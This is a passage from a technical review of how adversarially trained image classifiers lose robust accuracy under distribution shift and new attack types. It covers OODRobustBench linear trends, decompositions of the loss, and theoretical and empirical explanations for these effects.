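Someone choosing between models for use on shifted images can compare OOD robust accuracy directly, without any of these ratios. The BDM model's 44.4% is better than the FBF model's 25.3%, regardless of how much robustness each lost under shift. The discount is useful to an operator who has planned around a leaderboard figure and wants to know how many more attacks will succeed. For the BDM model, that is about 26 more per 100 images. Retention is suited to comparing groups that start from different levels, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The slope is useful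 to a developer deciding whether to invest in better ID robustness.

A model with higher retention can still lie further below the trend. The BDM model keeps more of its robustness than the FBF model, but it lies 0.9 points below the level that the fitted lines predict, compared with 0.4 points for FBF. The same conflict arises with clean accuracy. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) trained small vision transformers to copy another network's attention maps, which show what parts of an image that network uses. Ponnock measured robustness to shift as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, and across fifteen runs this ratio rose with the length of training (a correlation of 0.978). Measured as distance from a fitted line, robustness fell with longer training. The two measures rank models identically when their ID accuracy is equal, but they can disagree when it differs.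 Ponnock calls the ratio "effective robustness", the name that Miller and colleagues use for the distance.

Ratios based on clean accuracy can also be a poor guide to robust accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) compares a method called SAFT with full adversarial training and other methods. It reports the percentage of clean accuracy each model loses under shift and the model's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack on the shifted images. SAFT loses a smaller percentage of its clean accuracy than full adversarial training on only three of five benchmarks, but it has the highest accuracy under attack on every shift.

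### Unrecognised images and easier targets

A model can lose robust accuracy in two ways. It may recognise fewer of the shifted images even without an attack, or the images that it does recognise may be easier to attack. The survival rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that withstand the attack, separates the two:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × survival rate.

Li and colleagues don't make this split, but their published accuracies are enough to calculate it. The BDM model has 93.2% clean and 70.7% robust accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images, so its survival rate is 70.7 / 93.2 = 0.76. On shifted images it has 76.0% clean and 44.4% robust accuracy, and the survival rate drops to 0.58.

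About half of the 26.3-point drop in robust accuracy comes from images that the model no longer recognises, and the other half from a lower survival rate under attack among those it still does. If recognised images had withstood attack as often as before the shift, robust accuracy would have been 76.0 × 0.759 = 57.7%. The fall from 70.7% to 57.7%, or 13.0 points, is therefore due to lost recognition, and the further fall to 44.4%, or 13.3 points, is due to the lower survival rate.

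For Swin-L on ImageNet, clean accuracy falls from 78.9% to 45.8% and the survival rate from 0.76 to 0.51. If the survival rate had not changed, robust accuracy would have been 45.8 × 0.758 = 34.7%. The drop in clean accuracy therefore accounts for 25.1 points of the 36.2-point loss in robust accuracy, about two thirds, and the lower survival rate for 11.1. The two models have nearly the same survival rate on their original test images, so the ImageNet model's larger loss comes mainly from the drop in clean accuracy.

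These shares depend on the order of the calculation. Lowering the survival rate before clean accuracy reduces the share of the discount attributed to lost recognition from 50% to 38% for the BDM model and from 69% to 47% for Swin-L. The share is larger for Swin-L than for the BDM model in either order, but "two thirds" is the upper end of Swin-L's range.

The loss in robust accuracy can also be split using the boundary error (clean minus robust accuracy), but this overstates the part played by lower clean accuracy. It treats every image that the model no longer recognises as one that used to withstand attack, although about a quarter of the correctly classified original images did not. For the BDM model, the boundary error rises from 22.5 to 31.6 points, so this split attributes 17.2 points of the loss to lower clean accuracy and only 9.1 to attacks. For Swin-L, the figures are 33.1 and 3.1.

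Even the survival rate probably understates how much easier the images become to attack. The images that a model stops recognising under fog or blur were probably already close to its decision boundary, and so easy to attack. Removing them should raise the survival rate. Instead the rate falls, so the remaining images must have become vulnerable enough to outweigh this effect. Results for individual images could test this on the corrupted sets, where every picture has an undamaged original, but not on the natural sets, which contain different photographs.

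The balance between the two parts of the loss also varies with the kind of shift. The last two columns split the loss as before, with recognition first, for a hypothetical CIFAR-10 model that lies exactly on the fitted lines. The model has 90% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy, so its survival rate is 0.67.

| Shift | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Survival rate | Points lost to recognition | Points lost to easier attacks |
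|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 87% | 53% | 0.60 | 2 | 5 |
| Gaussian noise | 84% | 45% | 0.54 | 4 | 11 |
| Motion blur | 81% | 41% | 0.50 | 6 | 13 |
| CINIC-10 | 63% | 34% | 0.53 | 18 | 8 |
| Contrast | 51% | 18% | 0.36 | 26 | 15 |
| CIFAR10-R | 35% | 10% | 0.30 | 37 | 13 |

The values for noise, contrast and CIFAR10-R are rough because the clean-accuracy lines fit less well there, but the pattern is clear. Under JPEG compression, noise and blur, the model recognises nearly as many images without an attack as before, and most of the loss comes from images that have become easier to attack. Under motion blur, for example, clean accuracy falls by 9 points and robust accuracy by 19, so a developer who tested only clean accuracy would underestimate the loss of robustness. On CINIC-10 and CIFAR10-R, where the photographs or drawings themselves are different, most of the loss comes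 from images that the model gets wrong without any attack.

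## For which shifts, attacks and models does the linear trend weaken or fail?

Li and colleagues find relatively weak linear fits for CIFAR10-R (artistic renditions), ImageNet-A (hard photographs), and the noise, fog and contrast corruptions. The strength of the fit depends on the group of models. For robust accuracy under fog, R² is 0.97 among the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models but 0.83 among the ImageNet models. They don't list pixelation among the weak fits, but its R² drops from 0.99 on CIFAR-10 to 0.73 on ImageNet.

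### Large losses and weak correlations

Models can lose most of their robust accuracy under a shift and still lie close to a line. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models lose 38 points on CIFAR10-R and only 9 under Gaussian noise, yet R² is higher for CIFAR10-R (0.93 against 0.86). R² measures how closely the models follow the line, however low it lies, so it would be 1 if every model lost exactly 38 points.

R² even makes the fit for CIFAR10-R look worse than it is. The typical distance of a model from the line, in points, follows from the slope and R²:

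typical distance = slope × s × √((1 − R²) / R²)

Here s is the standard deviation of ID robust accuracy across the models. If s is 8 points, the typical distance from the line is about 0.5 points for CIFAR10-R and 0.7 for CIFAR-10.1, so the models lie about equally close to both lines. R² is lower for CIFAR10-R than for CIFAR-10.1 (0.99) because the CIFAR10-R line is so flat (slope 0.25) that even a small scatter is a noticeable share of the total variation. Under Gaussian noise, the typical distance is about 2.2 points, four times that for CIFAR10-R, so noise is a much more serious exception to the trend.

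ImageNet-A is the extreme case of a flat trend line, with a slope of 0.02. Two models that are 10 points apart on the original test set should therefore differ by only 0.2 points on ImageNet-A, or 10 of the 5,000 test images. Small peculiarities of a model can easily outweigh this difference.

On ImageNet, the linear fit for fog and contrast seems to be weaker because the relation is curved. R² is 0.83 for fog and 0.86 for contrast, but the rank correlation, which is 1 when the models rank in the same order on both test sets, is 0.97 for both shifts. The fitted line for fog reaches zero at an ID robust accuracy of about 30%, and some models are below that. Their robust accuracy in fog can't be negative, so the points must flatten out near zero, and a straight line fits them poorly. Pixelation has a lower rank correlation, 0.90, so more models change rank.

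### What happens when the weak models are removed

Li and colleagues also refitted the CIFAR-10 lines while gradually raising their 110% threshold for combined clean and robust accuracy, and finally using only the public models. Among the ℓ∞ models, R² fell considerably for CIFAR10-R, noise, fog, glass blur, frost and contrast. Li and colleagues conclude that the models that deviate from the trend are mostly strong public ones, probably because developers trained these in more varied ways. The varied designs of the networks they trained themselves seem to affect the fit less.

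A large number of similar weak models can hide such exceptions. For example, a study could include 300 networks from one training recipe that typically lie half a point from a line, and 30 stronger networks from many different recipes that typically lie 3 points from it. If OOD robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 points across all 330 networks, R² would be 0.96. For the 30 strong networks alone, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the same line would give an R² of only 0.44. The line would therefore be much less useful for choosing among the strong networks than the overall R² suggests. Adding another 300 networks from the first recipe would make the overall fit look better without adding information about the strong ones.

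But a falling R² doesn't prove that strong models follow the trend less closely than weak ones. Removing the weak models also narrows the range of robust accuracy, which lowers R² even if the scatter stays the same. If the range shrinks by half, an R² of 0.99 falls to 0.96, but an R² of 0.86 falls to 0.61. R² therefore drops most where the fit was already weak, as Li and colleagues observed. Comparing weak and strong models' distances from the line, in percentage points, would show how much of the decline comes from real exceptions to the trend. The evidence for noise is more direct, because all the extreme failures Li and colleagues observed under noise were in public models.

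The results for the ℓ2 models are also less clear than Li and colleagues' summary suggests. They report a similar decline in that group, but in their plots most of the fits for robust accuracy don't weaken much as the threshold rises. The fits get clearly worse only when the group is limited to the public models, and there are only about 20 of these, so one or two unusual networks can change R² a lot.

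### Do linear trends reflect the choice of models?

Researchers have had a similar dispute about clean accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies tested too narrow a selection of models and so missed cases where OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. This can happen when a feature that helps on the original images misleads on the shifted ones. If cows usually stand on grass in the training images and on sand in the shifted ones, a network that relies more on the background will have higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy.

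Teney and colleagues ran their main experiment on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides whose OOD images come from a different hospital. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training, then retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data with ten new seeds, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built on the same network, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy in nearly all cases, mostly because the classifiers had been trained for different lengths of time. They then trained more classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. These covered a wider range of accuracies and made the inverse pattern obvious, although some plots also had a region where both accuracies rose together.

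The pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues changed which models they selected. They kept only the classifiers from the first experiment that had been trained for ten passes, and plotted all ten networks together. The points formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracy but widely varying OOD accuracy. They also found inverse correlations, to different extents, on four of five other datasets. They criticise studies that discard models with lower ID accuracy, since this leaves only a thin vertical slice of the plot. In one benchmark they discuss, every method had 98–99% ID accuracy, so the benchmark could hardly have revealed a trade-off.

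Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trace inverse correlations to the training data instead. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the type of object was correlated with the region of the world, and corrupted the labels with probability 0.5. Among networks that had memorised all the training labels, including the wrong ones, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The correlation was positive without label noise, and positive but weaker among networks that trained on noisy labels without memorising all of them. On coloured handwritten digits, the correlation was positive with little label noise and negative with more.

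Their theory explains how memorisation can do this. A network that memorises wrong labels needs something to tell those images apart, so it gives weight to features that have nothing to do with the class. Sanyal and colleagues analyse a linear classifier that uses k such features, with weights between τ and M in size. The shift moves these features against the classifier by γ on average (weighted by the size of the weights), with random variation of size σ. If the classifier puts an image in the positive class with a score of at most C, and C is no larger than kτγ, the shift changes that decision with a probability of at least

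1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)).

For example, if τ, M and σ are all 1, γ is 0.5 and C is 10, the probability is at least 34% with 30 irrelevant features and more than 99.9% with 100. In the simulations, more training data raised ID accuracy, but it lowered OOD accuracy when the labels were noisy.

Both studies concern clean accuracy, so neither shows that robust accuracy on shifted images can fall as ID robust accuracy rises. Teney and colleagues mention adversarial examples only briefly, as an extreme shift that produces a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, not between robust accuracy on ID images and on shifted images.

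ID robust accuracy in the main OODRobustBench fits runs from about 20% to 70%, so the objection about thin slices doesn't apply to them. The wider point about selection still applies, because Li and colleagues varied the design, loss and settings of their own networks but not the length of training, and varying that length produced much of the inverse pattern in the Camelyon17 experiment. A direct test would be to save an adversarially trained network after each pass through the data and attack every saved version on both the original and the shifted images. The mechanism Sanyal and colleagues describe seems less of a threat to the trend, because a far smaller share of labels is wrong in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than in their satellite experiment.

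### Sudden collapses under noise

The most striking exception in the benchmark is HAT, the WideResNet-28-10 that lies 3.2 points below the fitted lines for dataset shift. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained this network with additional synthetic images, and it has 61% robust accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set. Its losses under noise are several times the average:

| Corruption | Average loss of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, points | Loss of this network, points |
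|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 9 | 46 |
| Impulse noise | 12 | 43 |
| Shot noise | 8 | 38 |

Part of the difference arises because the network starts with high robust accuracy, and stronger models lose more under noise. The fitted line for Gaussian noise predicts a loss of about 15 points for a model this robust, so the network is about 31 points below the line. Each corruption makes up one thirtieth of the overall score for dataset shift. A shortfall of 31 points under all three types of noise would therefore lower that score by 3.1 points, almost exactly the network's distance from the fitted lines. Judged by the overall score alone, the network would seem only slightly disappointing, even though it keeps just 15% robust accuracy under Gaussian noise.

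The training method alone can't explain the collapse, because three other RobustBench networks trained with the same method, including a ResNet-18 that also used synthetic images, don't collapse. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is specific to this implementation or training run.

Other collapses occur consistently in networks trained with AutoAugment or IDBH, two data augmentation schemes, which randomly alter the training images to make them more varied. Li and colleagues didn't find this effect with the other augmentation schemes they tested. They suggest that the cause may be an image operation that only AutoAugment and IDBH use, but they haven't identified it. One could look for it by removing the operations one at a time, retraining the network and measuring its robust accuracy under noise again.

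Networks trained with a recipe by Debenedetti and others also lose an unusually large amount of robust accuracy under Gaussian and shot noise, though less than those trained with HAT. The recipe combines many techniques, so it reveals little about the cause, and there may be more than one. Until the causes are found, the only way to know whether a particular network is affected is to attack it on noisy images, because ID robust accuracy does not predict this loss.

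### Attacks that the models were not trained against

The benchmark's threat shifts test each model against six new attacks on the original images. Of these, one limits the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm and one its ℓ2 norm. Models trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 are tested with an ℓ∞ limit of 12/255 and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, while models trained against ℓ2 perturbations of 0.5 are tested with an ℓ2 limit of 1 and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

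The other four attacks change the image in ways that an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit doesn't describe well:

- ReColor changes the colours of the whole picture by a common rule, so that similar colours change in similar ways.
- StAdv moves pixels to slightly different positions, which bends the shapes in the picture.
- PPGD and LPA can change the pixels in any way that keeps the picture similar according to LPIPS, a measure that compares how a trained neural network responds to two images. It is meant to approximate how different the images look to a person. PPGD works like PGD, while LPA adds a penalty for exceeding the limit.

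Robust accuracy under the six new attacks is on average 18 points lower than under the training attack for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, 42 points lower for the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models and 22 points lower for the ImageNet models. The table gives the R² of the linear fits between robust accuracy under the training attack and under the new attacks. Its last column gives the accuracy under the new attacks that the fitted lines predict for a CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model with 50% robust accuracy under its training attack.

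| New attack | R², CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | R², CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | R², ImageNet ℓ∞ | Robust accuracy on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 31% |
| ℓ2 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 61% |
| ReColor | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 62% |
| PPGD | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 7% |
| StAdv | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 6% |
| LPA | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 1% |

Robustness carries over well to other ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits, with an R² above 0.7 in every group. The linear fit is closer when only the size of the limit changes than when the distance measure changes too. For ReColor, the fit is good among models trained against ℓ∞ attacks but only moderate among those trained against ℓ2 attacks. This may be because a mild recolouring changes many pixels slightly, much as an ℓ∞ attack may.

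ID robust accuracy barely predicts how well a CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model will do against StAdv and LPA. These attacks defeat nearly all such models, leaving little variation for a line to explain. A few models trained with unusual methods do far better under threat shift than their ID robust accuracy would suggest, which weakens the fit further. Still, the order of the models isn't completely random, with a rank correlation of 0.44 for StAdv and 0.55 for LPA.

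The average over all six attacks still has an R² of 0.84 among the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, but nearly 90% of its slope comes from the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ReColor attacks. So the average can rise steadily from model to model while robust accuracy under LPA stays close to zero.

The choice of models can also lower a correlation as well as raise it. Among the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models, the networks that Li and colleagues trained follow a different line from the public networks, most visibly under PPGD. A single line fits the combined group poorly, and removing either set improves the fit. Among the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, by contrast, removing the weaker models worsens the fits for ReColor and the ℓ2 attack.

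Robust accuracy on shifted images often predicts robustness to these new attacks slightly better than robust accuracy on the original images does. For StAdv, R² rises from 0.33 to 0.41 among the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models and from 0.52 to 0.66 among the ImageNet models. Li and colleagues suggest that dataset shift and threat shift may be more deeply connected. However, the improvement is small for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, and for ReColor on ImageNet R² falls slightly, from 0.95 to 0.93.

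## Why would there be a linear trend, and why does it lie so low?

Theories of the linear trend explain why accuracy on one set of unattacked images can follow accuracy on another so closely, and two of them extend easily to attacks. Explanations for the size of the drop in robust accuracy come mostly from experiments on the cues that adversarially trained networks use.

### Theories of the clean trend

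The theory of Miller and colleagues uses an artificial task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. An image is a list x of d numbers. The average image is μ for one class and −μ for the other, and every number also carries random noise of size σ. The shift multiplies the average by α and the noise by γ, and it moves the average by a distance β in a random direction. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and picks the class from the sign of the sum. If w is the list of weights, its accuracy is

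Φ( w·μ / (σ‖w‖₂) ),

where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w and Φ is the normal distribution function. On the probit scale, accuracy is just the fraction in the brackets, and the shift multiplies this fraction by α/γ. The random movement hardly matters, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to any fixed w. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|OOD accuracy − (α/γ) × ID accuracy| ≤ (β / (γσ)) √(2 log(2/δ) / d),

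with both accuracies on the probit scale. For 3,072 numbers (as in a CIFAR-10 image), β = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.025, or about one percentage point. All linear classifiers therefore lie close to the same line, provided that their weights don't depend on the direction of the shift. The proof fails if an adversary chooses the direction after seeing the weights, or if the classifier learned about the direction from other training data.

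Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, derive an exact linear relation from different assumptions. They study a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed, so training sets only the output weights. The network predicts a number from Gaussian inputs. The shift changes how much the inputs vary in each direction, but not the rule that links inputs to answers. They let the network and the dataset grow very large, use no regularisation, and assume more hidden units than training examples. Then, as the network's width changes, its squared error on the shifted inputs is a linear function of its squared error on the original ones. With fewer hidden units than examples, the relation is strongly curved.

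This theory also predicts the slope. A shift is hard if the test inputs vary relatively more in directions in which the training inputs varied little. If the overall scale of the inputs stays the same, the slope for a hard shift is at least 1, so any improvement on the original inputs brings at least as large an improvement on the shifted ones. Clean accuracy can behave this way. Tripuraneni and colleagues cite an earlier finding that one more point on CIFAR-10 tends to come with 1.7 more points on CIFAR-10.1. For robust accuracy on the same two test sets, the slope is only 0.82. The theory doesn't model attacks, so the lower slope doesn't refute it, but the theory can't explain the robust trend by itself.

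Both theories assume a particular kind of data. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) bases its explanation on the similarity between models instead. If a model with 70% accuracy and one with 80% made their mistakes independently, the weaker one would be right and the stronger one wrong on 14% of images. Among 66 ImageNet models, this share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three quarters of them.

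Suppose each stronger model classifies correctly every image that the weaker ones do, plus some more. A medium model then adds one batch of correct images to those of a weak model, and a strong model adds another. If the shift changes the size of both batches by about the same factor, the three models stay on a line. Between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the frequency of any mixed pattern of right and wrong answers among three models changed by a factor between 0.69 and 1.38, give or take less than a percentage point. If models with 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy are perfectly ordered in this way, such a change can move the middle one at most 5.5 points off the line through the other two. Mania and Sra construct an example without this ordering in which the middle model is 16 points off.

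Mania and Sra's analysis also weakens one argument for the Gaussian theory, that a line fits the data well on the probit scale. On ImageNet-V2 that line has an R² of 0.998, against 0.988 for a line in raw percentages. But two straight segments in raw percentages reach 0.997. Mania and Sra expect two segments to fit much better than one when some model lies as far from the line joining the weakest and strongest models as their bound allows.

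Their proof depends only on which images a model gets right, so it still works if "right" means right under every permitted perturbation. Robust accuracy would follow a line if more robust networks withstood the attack on nearly all the images on which less robust ones did, and if the shift only moderately changed how often each pattern of success occurs. The first condition is plausible because the models are trained in similar ways, and it would be easy to check on the OODRobustBench models. The second is harder to meet. Even on CIFAR-10.1, a mild shift, some rare patterns became up to 2.7 times as frequent for unattacked images, which is too much for a useful guarantee. Yet the robust trend there has an R² of 0.99, a closer fit than this theory can explain.

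### Adding an attack to the Gaussian model

An ℓ∞ attack can be added to the Gaussian model in a few steps. The result serves as an illustration rather than a theory of real networks, and it leaves out the random movement β.

The classifier is right when y(w·x) is positive. This quantity has an average of w·μ and a standard deviation of σ‖w‖₂. An attacker who may change every number by up to ε does the most damage by moving each one the full distance against the sign of its weight. This lowers y(w·x) by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. On the probit scale, with c for clean accuracy and z for robust accuracy on the original images,

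c = w·μ / (σ‖w‖₂),  z = c − a,  where a = ε‖w‖₁ / (σ‖w‖₂).

The shift turns w·μ into αw·μ and σ into γσ, but the attacker's limit ε stays the same. Robust accuracy on the shifted images is therefore

(αc − a) / γ = (α/γ) z − (1 − α) a / γ.

If the attack term a is the same for all models, the models lie on a straight line with the same slope as the clean trend. When α is below 1, this robust line also has a penalty of (1 − α)a/γ that the clean line lacks, because the shift weakens the signal that separates the classes but leaves the attacker as strong as before.

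Take α = 0.8, γ = 1.2, a = 0.8 and a classifier with c = 1.5:

| | Original images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.3% | 84.1% |
| Robust accuracy | 75.8% | 63.1% |

Without the penalty, robust accuracy on the shifted images would be 68.0%, so the penalty accounts for about 5 of the 12.7 points lost. The example also suggests one reason why the robust slope can be lower than the clean one in raw percentages. Near these values, one more point of ID clean accuracy brings 1.25 points on the shifted images, compared with 0.81 for one more point of ID robust accuracy. The probit slope is 0.67 in both cases, but the raw slopes differ because the clean accuracies are closer to 100%, where the probit scale is more stretched.

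Lower contrast is the clearest case of a weaker signal. If a shift halves all differences between images, both signal and noise, then α = γ = 0.5. Clean accuracy in the model stays at 93.3%, because the sign of the sum doesn't change. Robust accuracy drops from 75.8% to 46.0%, because the same ε is now twice as large relative to the signal and noise. Real networks also lose much of their clean accuracy under low contrast, and even the images they still recognise become much easier to attack.

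### Checking the illustration against real networks

The Gaussian model gives a line only if the attack term is similar across classifiers, which the model doesn't guarantee. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ can be anywhere from 1, for a classifier that uses a single input, to about 55, for one that weights all 3,072 inputs equally. For real networks, an equivalent of a is the difference between clean and robust accuracy on the probit scale. Li and colleagues list both accuracies for 20 CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The difference is between 0.90 and 1.02 for 14 of them, and between 0.79 and 1.16 for all 20. The condition therefore holds roughly, at least among these published networks.

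The formula also predicts which networks should lie above or below the line. Of two networks with the same ID robust accuracy, the one with higher clean accuracy has the larger attack term, so it should do worse under attack on shifted images. The results for the six networks outside the narrow range are consistent with this. The three with small attack terms lie 0.3 to 1.2 points above the fitted lines for dataset shift, and the three with large ones lie 0.4 to 1.4 points below. But six networks are weak evidence, and the toy model exaggerates the effect. The DyART network and another network on the list both have an ID robust accuracy of almost 65%, but their clean accuracies are about 94% and 88.5%. With α and γ chosen to match the top network on the leaderboard (BDM), the formula predicts a gap of about 5 points between them on shifted images, while the measured gap is less than 2 points.

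The same values, α = 0.53 and γ = 1.12, work fairly well for FBF, a much weaker network. They give 68% clean and 29% robust accuracy on the shifted images, compared with measured values of 65% and 25%. The calculation fails on ImageNet, where Swin-L has 45.8% clean accuracy on shifted images, because a two-class model can fall below 50% only if the signal reverses.

The toy model fails in a more basic way under noise. A CIFAR-10 network that lies on the fitted lines, with 90% clean and 60% robust accuracy, drops to about 84% and 45% under Gaussian noise. In the toy model, extra noise raises γ and leaves α at 1. The drop in clean accuracy then implies γ = 1.29, which gives a robust accuracy of 58% instead of 45%. This is probably because a linear classifier has the same weights for every picture, whereas a neural network's sensitivity to small changes differs from picture to picture and may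 be higher on noisy ones. The toy model also has only two classes, spreads its noise evenly over all directions, and has no cues that are useful in one set of images and misleading in another.

### Backgrounds and other unreliable cues

Adversarial training can itself make a network depend more on such cues. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, study linear regression with core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which merely correlate with the core ones. They show that a linear predictor with weights θ has an average squared error under attack of

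(1 − 2/π) s² + ( √(2/π) s + ε‖θ‖ )²,

where s is the typical size of its error without an attack. The meaning of ‖θ‖ depends on the attack. It is the Euclidean length of the weights for ℓ2 attacks and the sum of their absolute values for ℓ∞ attacks.

Suppose a predictor has a weight of 1 on a core feature and moves half of it to a spurious feature. The Euclidean length of the weights falls from 1 to 0.71, so an ℓ2 attack does less damage, which can outweigh a somewhat larger ordinary error. The weights still sum to 1, so the move doesn't help against an ℓ∞ attack. If the spurious feature has a larger scale, a smaller weight on it has the same effect, so the sum falls and an ℓ∞ attack does less damage too. This matches the calculations of Moayeri and colleagues, in which ℓ2 training increased reliance on spurious features in general and ℓ∞ training did so only when those features had a larger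 scale.

They then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks on five datasets, using ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 models trained against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks, with five limits on attack size for each. ImageNet-9 puts objects on new backgrounds, either from the same class or from a random one, and the gap between the two accuracies measures how much a network relies on the background. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger gap than ordinarily trained ones, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. For the ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 limit, random backgrounds caused a relative drop in accuracy of 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, which shows land birds and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, the gap was larger for all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ ones.

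The result also depended on the kind of shift. The ratio of OOD to ID accuracy was lower after adversarial training on ObjectNet, which changes the backgrounds, but about the same for all networks on ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions and leaves the backgrounds in place. These are all clean accuracies. They could explain why adversarially trained networks recognise fewer objects in photographs from a new source, but the evidence is much stronger for ℓ2 training than for the ℓ∞ training behind most of the robust trend. ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, so backgrounds may not be the only cause of the lower ratio.

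In one experiment with attacks, Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green so that the tint correlated with the class, and trained ResNet-18 networks on them. On test images with the same tints, a stronger correlation raised accuracy under attack by up to four times as much as it raised clean accuracy. A network's ID robust accuracy may therefore depend partly on cues that images from another source lack, in which case changing the source would make the network worse at both recognizing images and resisting attacks. Attacking these networks on images with the tints removed or swapped would test this directly.

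Adversarial training doesn't always increase reliance on spurious features. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, replace adversarial training with a simpler two-stage procedure. They fit a linear classifier to clean data, perturb the data against it, and fit a new classifier to the perturbed data. The data have a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious feature that matches it in a share ζ of the training examples and in half of the test examples.

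When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature separated its two values more clearly than the core feature did, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations lowered accuracy on the balanced data. But ℓ∞ perturbations could raise it when the correlation was moderate, or when it was strong and the core feature was the clearer one. A rough calculation gives the intuition. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1 takes the same amount from the average signal of each feature:

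| Case | Core signal | Average spurious signal |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate correlation (ζ = 0.7), equally clear features | 1.0 → 0.9 (−10%) | 0.4 → 0.3 (−25%) |
| Strong correlation (ζ = 0.95), spurious feature twice as clear | 1.0 → 0.9 (−10%) | 1.8 → 1.7 (−6%) |

In the moderate case the spurious feature loses a larger share of its signal than the core feature does, so the new classifier relies on it less. In the other case the core feature loses the larger share. Wang and colleagues found similar patterns with standard adversarial training, but only for linear classifiers on artificial data with two features. They note that the separability of features is hard to measure in real images, so one can't yet tell which case applies to CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Their result also concerns clean accuracy on the balanced data, not accuracy under attack.

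### Fine detail and coarse structure

*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) offers an explanation based on spatial frequency. High frequencies carry fine detail such as texture, and low frequencies carry coarse structure such as overall shape. Small perturbations can disturb fine detail, so adversarial training pushes a network towards coarse structure. Adversarial training also adds many images with nearly the same mix of frequencies as the originals. Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that this makes the network worse at images with a different mix.

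They compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on 17 altered versions of ImageNet pictures, using 16 broad classes. These are some of the clean accuracies of a ResNet-50:

| Alteration | Ordinary training | ℓ∞ adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale only | 97% | 91% |
| Changed contrast | 84% | 29% |
| Uniform noise | 38% | 26% |
| Fine detail only (high-pass) | 34% | 31% |
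| Coarse structure only (low-pass) | 39% | 39% |
| Mild distortion (eidolon I) | 49% | 64% |
| Shape of one class, texture of another | 17% | 43% |

The striking fall under changed contrast fits the account, because contrast mainly alters the lowest frequencies, on which the robust network depends most. Fog and contrast are also the corruptions that reduce the robust accuracy of robust networks most in OODRobustBench. The last two rows fit as well, since these pictures have a fairly normal mix of frequencies and attention to shape helps in classifying them.

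The rest of the table supports it less. For this network, removing the coarse structure or the fine detail lowers accuracy by at most 3 points, less than the 6 points lost on pictures that are almost unaltered. Adversarial training also improves convolutional networks' accuracy on pictures with a painted style but lowers a transformer's. Gavrikov and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation doesn't cover this.

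Frequencies and backgrounds mainly explain lost clean accuracy. Backgrounds are the more plausible explanation for new photographs, and frequencies for fog and contrast. Neither explains why images that a network still recognises become easier to attack, which accounts for most of the robust accuracy lost under noise, blur and JPEG compression. These images become easier to attack only if the margin between the right class and the others shrinks, as in the Gaussian model, or if the network reacts more strongly to small changes in shifted images.

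### Bounds on robust error after a shift

Recent mathematical bounds contain both quantities. Yang, Lee and Kim (2025), in *TAROT*, study networks that learn from labelled images of one source and unlabelled images of another. Apart from terms that shrink as the samples grow, their bound is

OOD robust error ≤ ID margin error + discrepancy + λ + 2εL/ρ.

The margin error is the average penalty over unattacked images, where the network is penalized for getting an image wrong or getting it right by a margin of less than ρ. The discrepancy compares how far two classifiers can disagree on attacked OOD images and on clean ID images. λ is the combined margin error of the best single classifier available on both sources. L measures how fast the network's scores can change near an OOD image, and adversarial training tends to reduce it.

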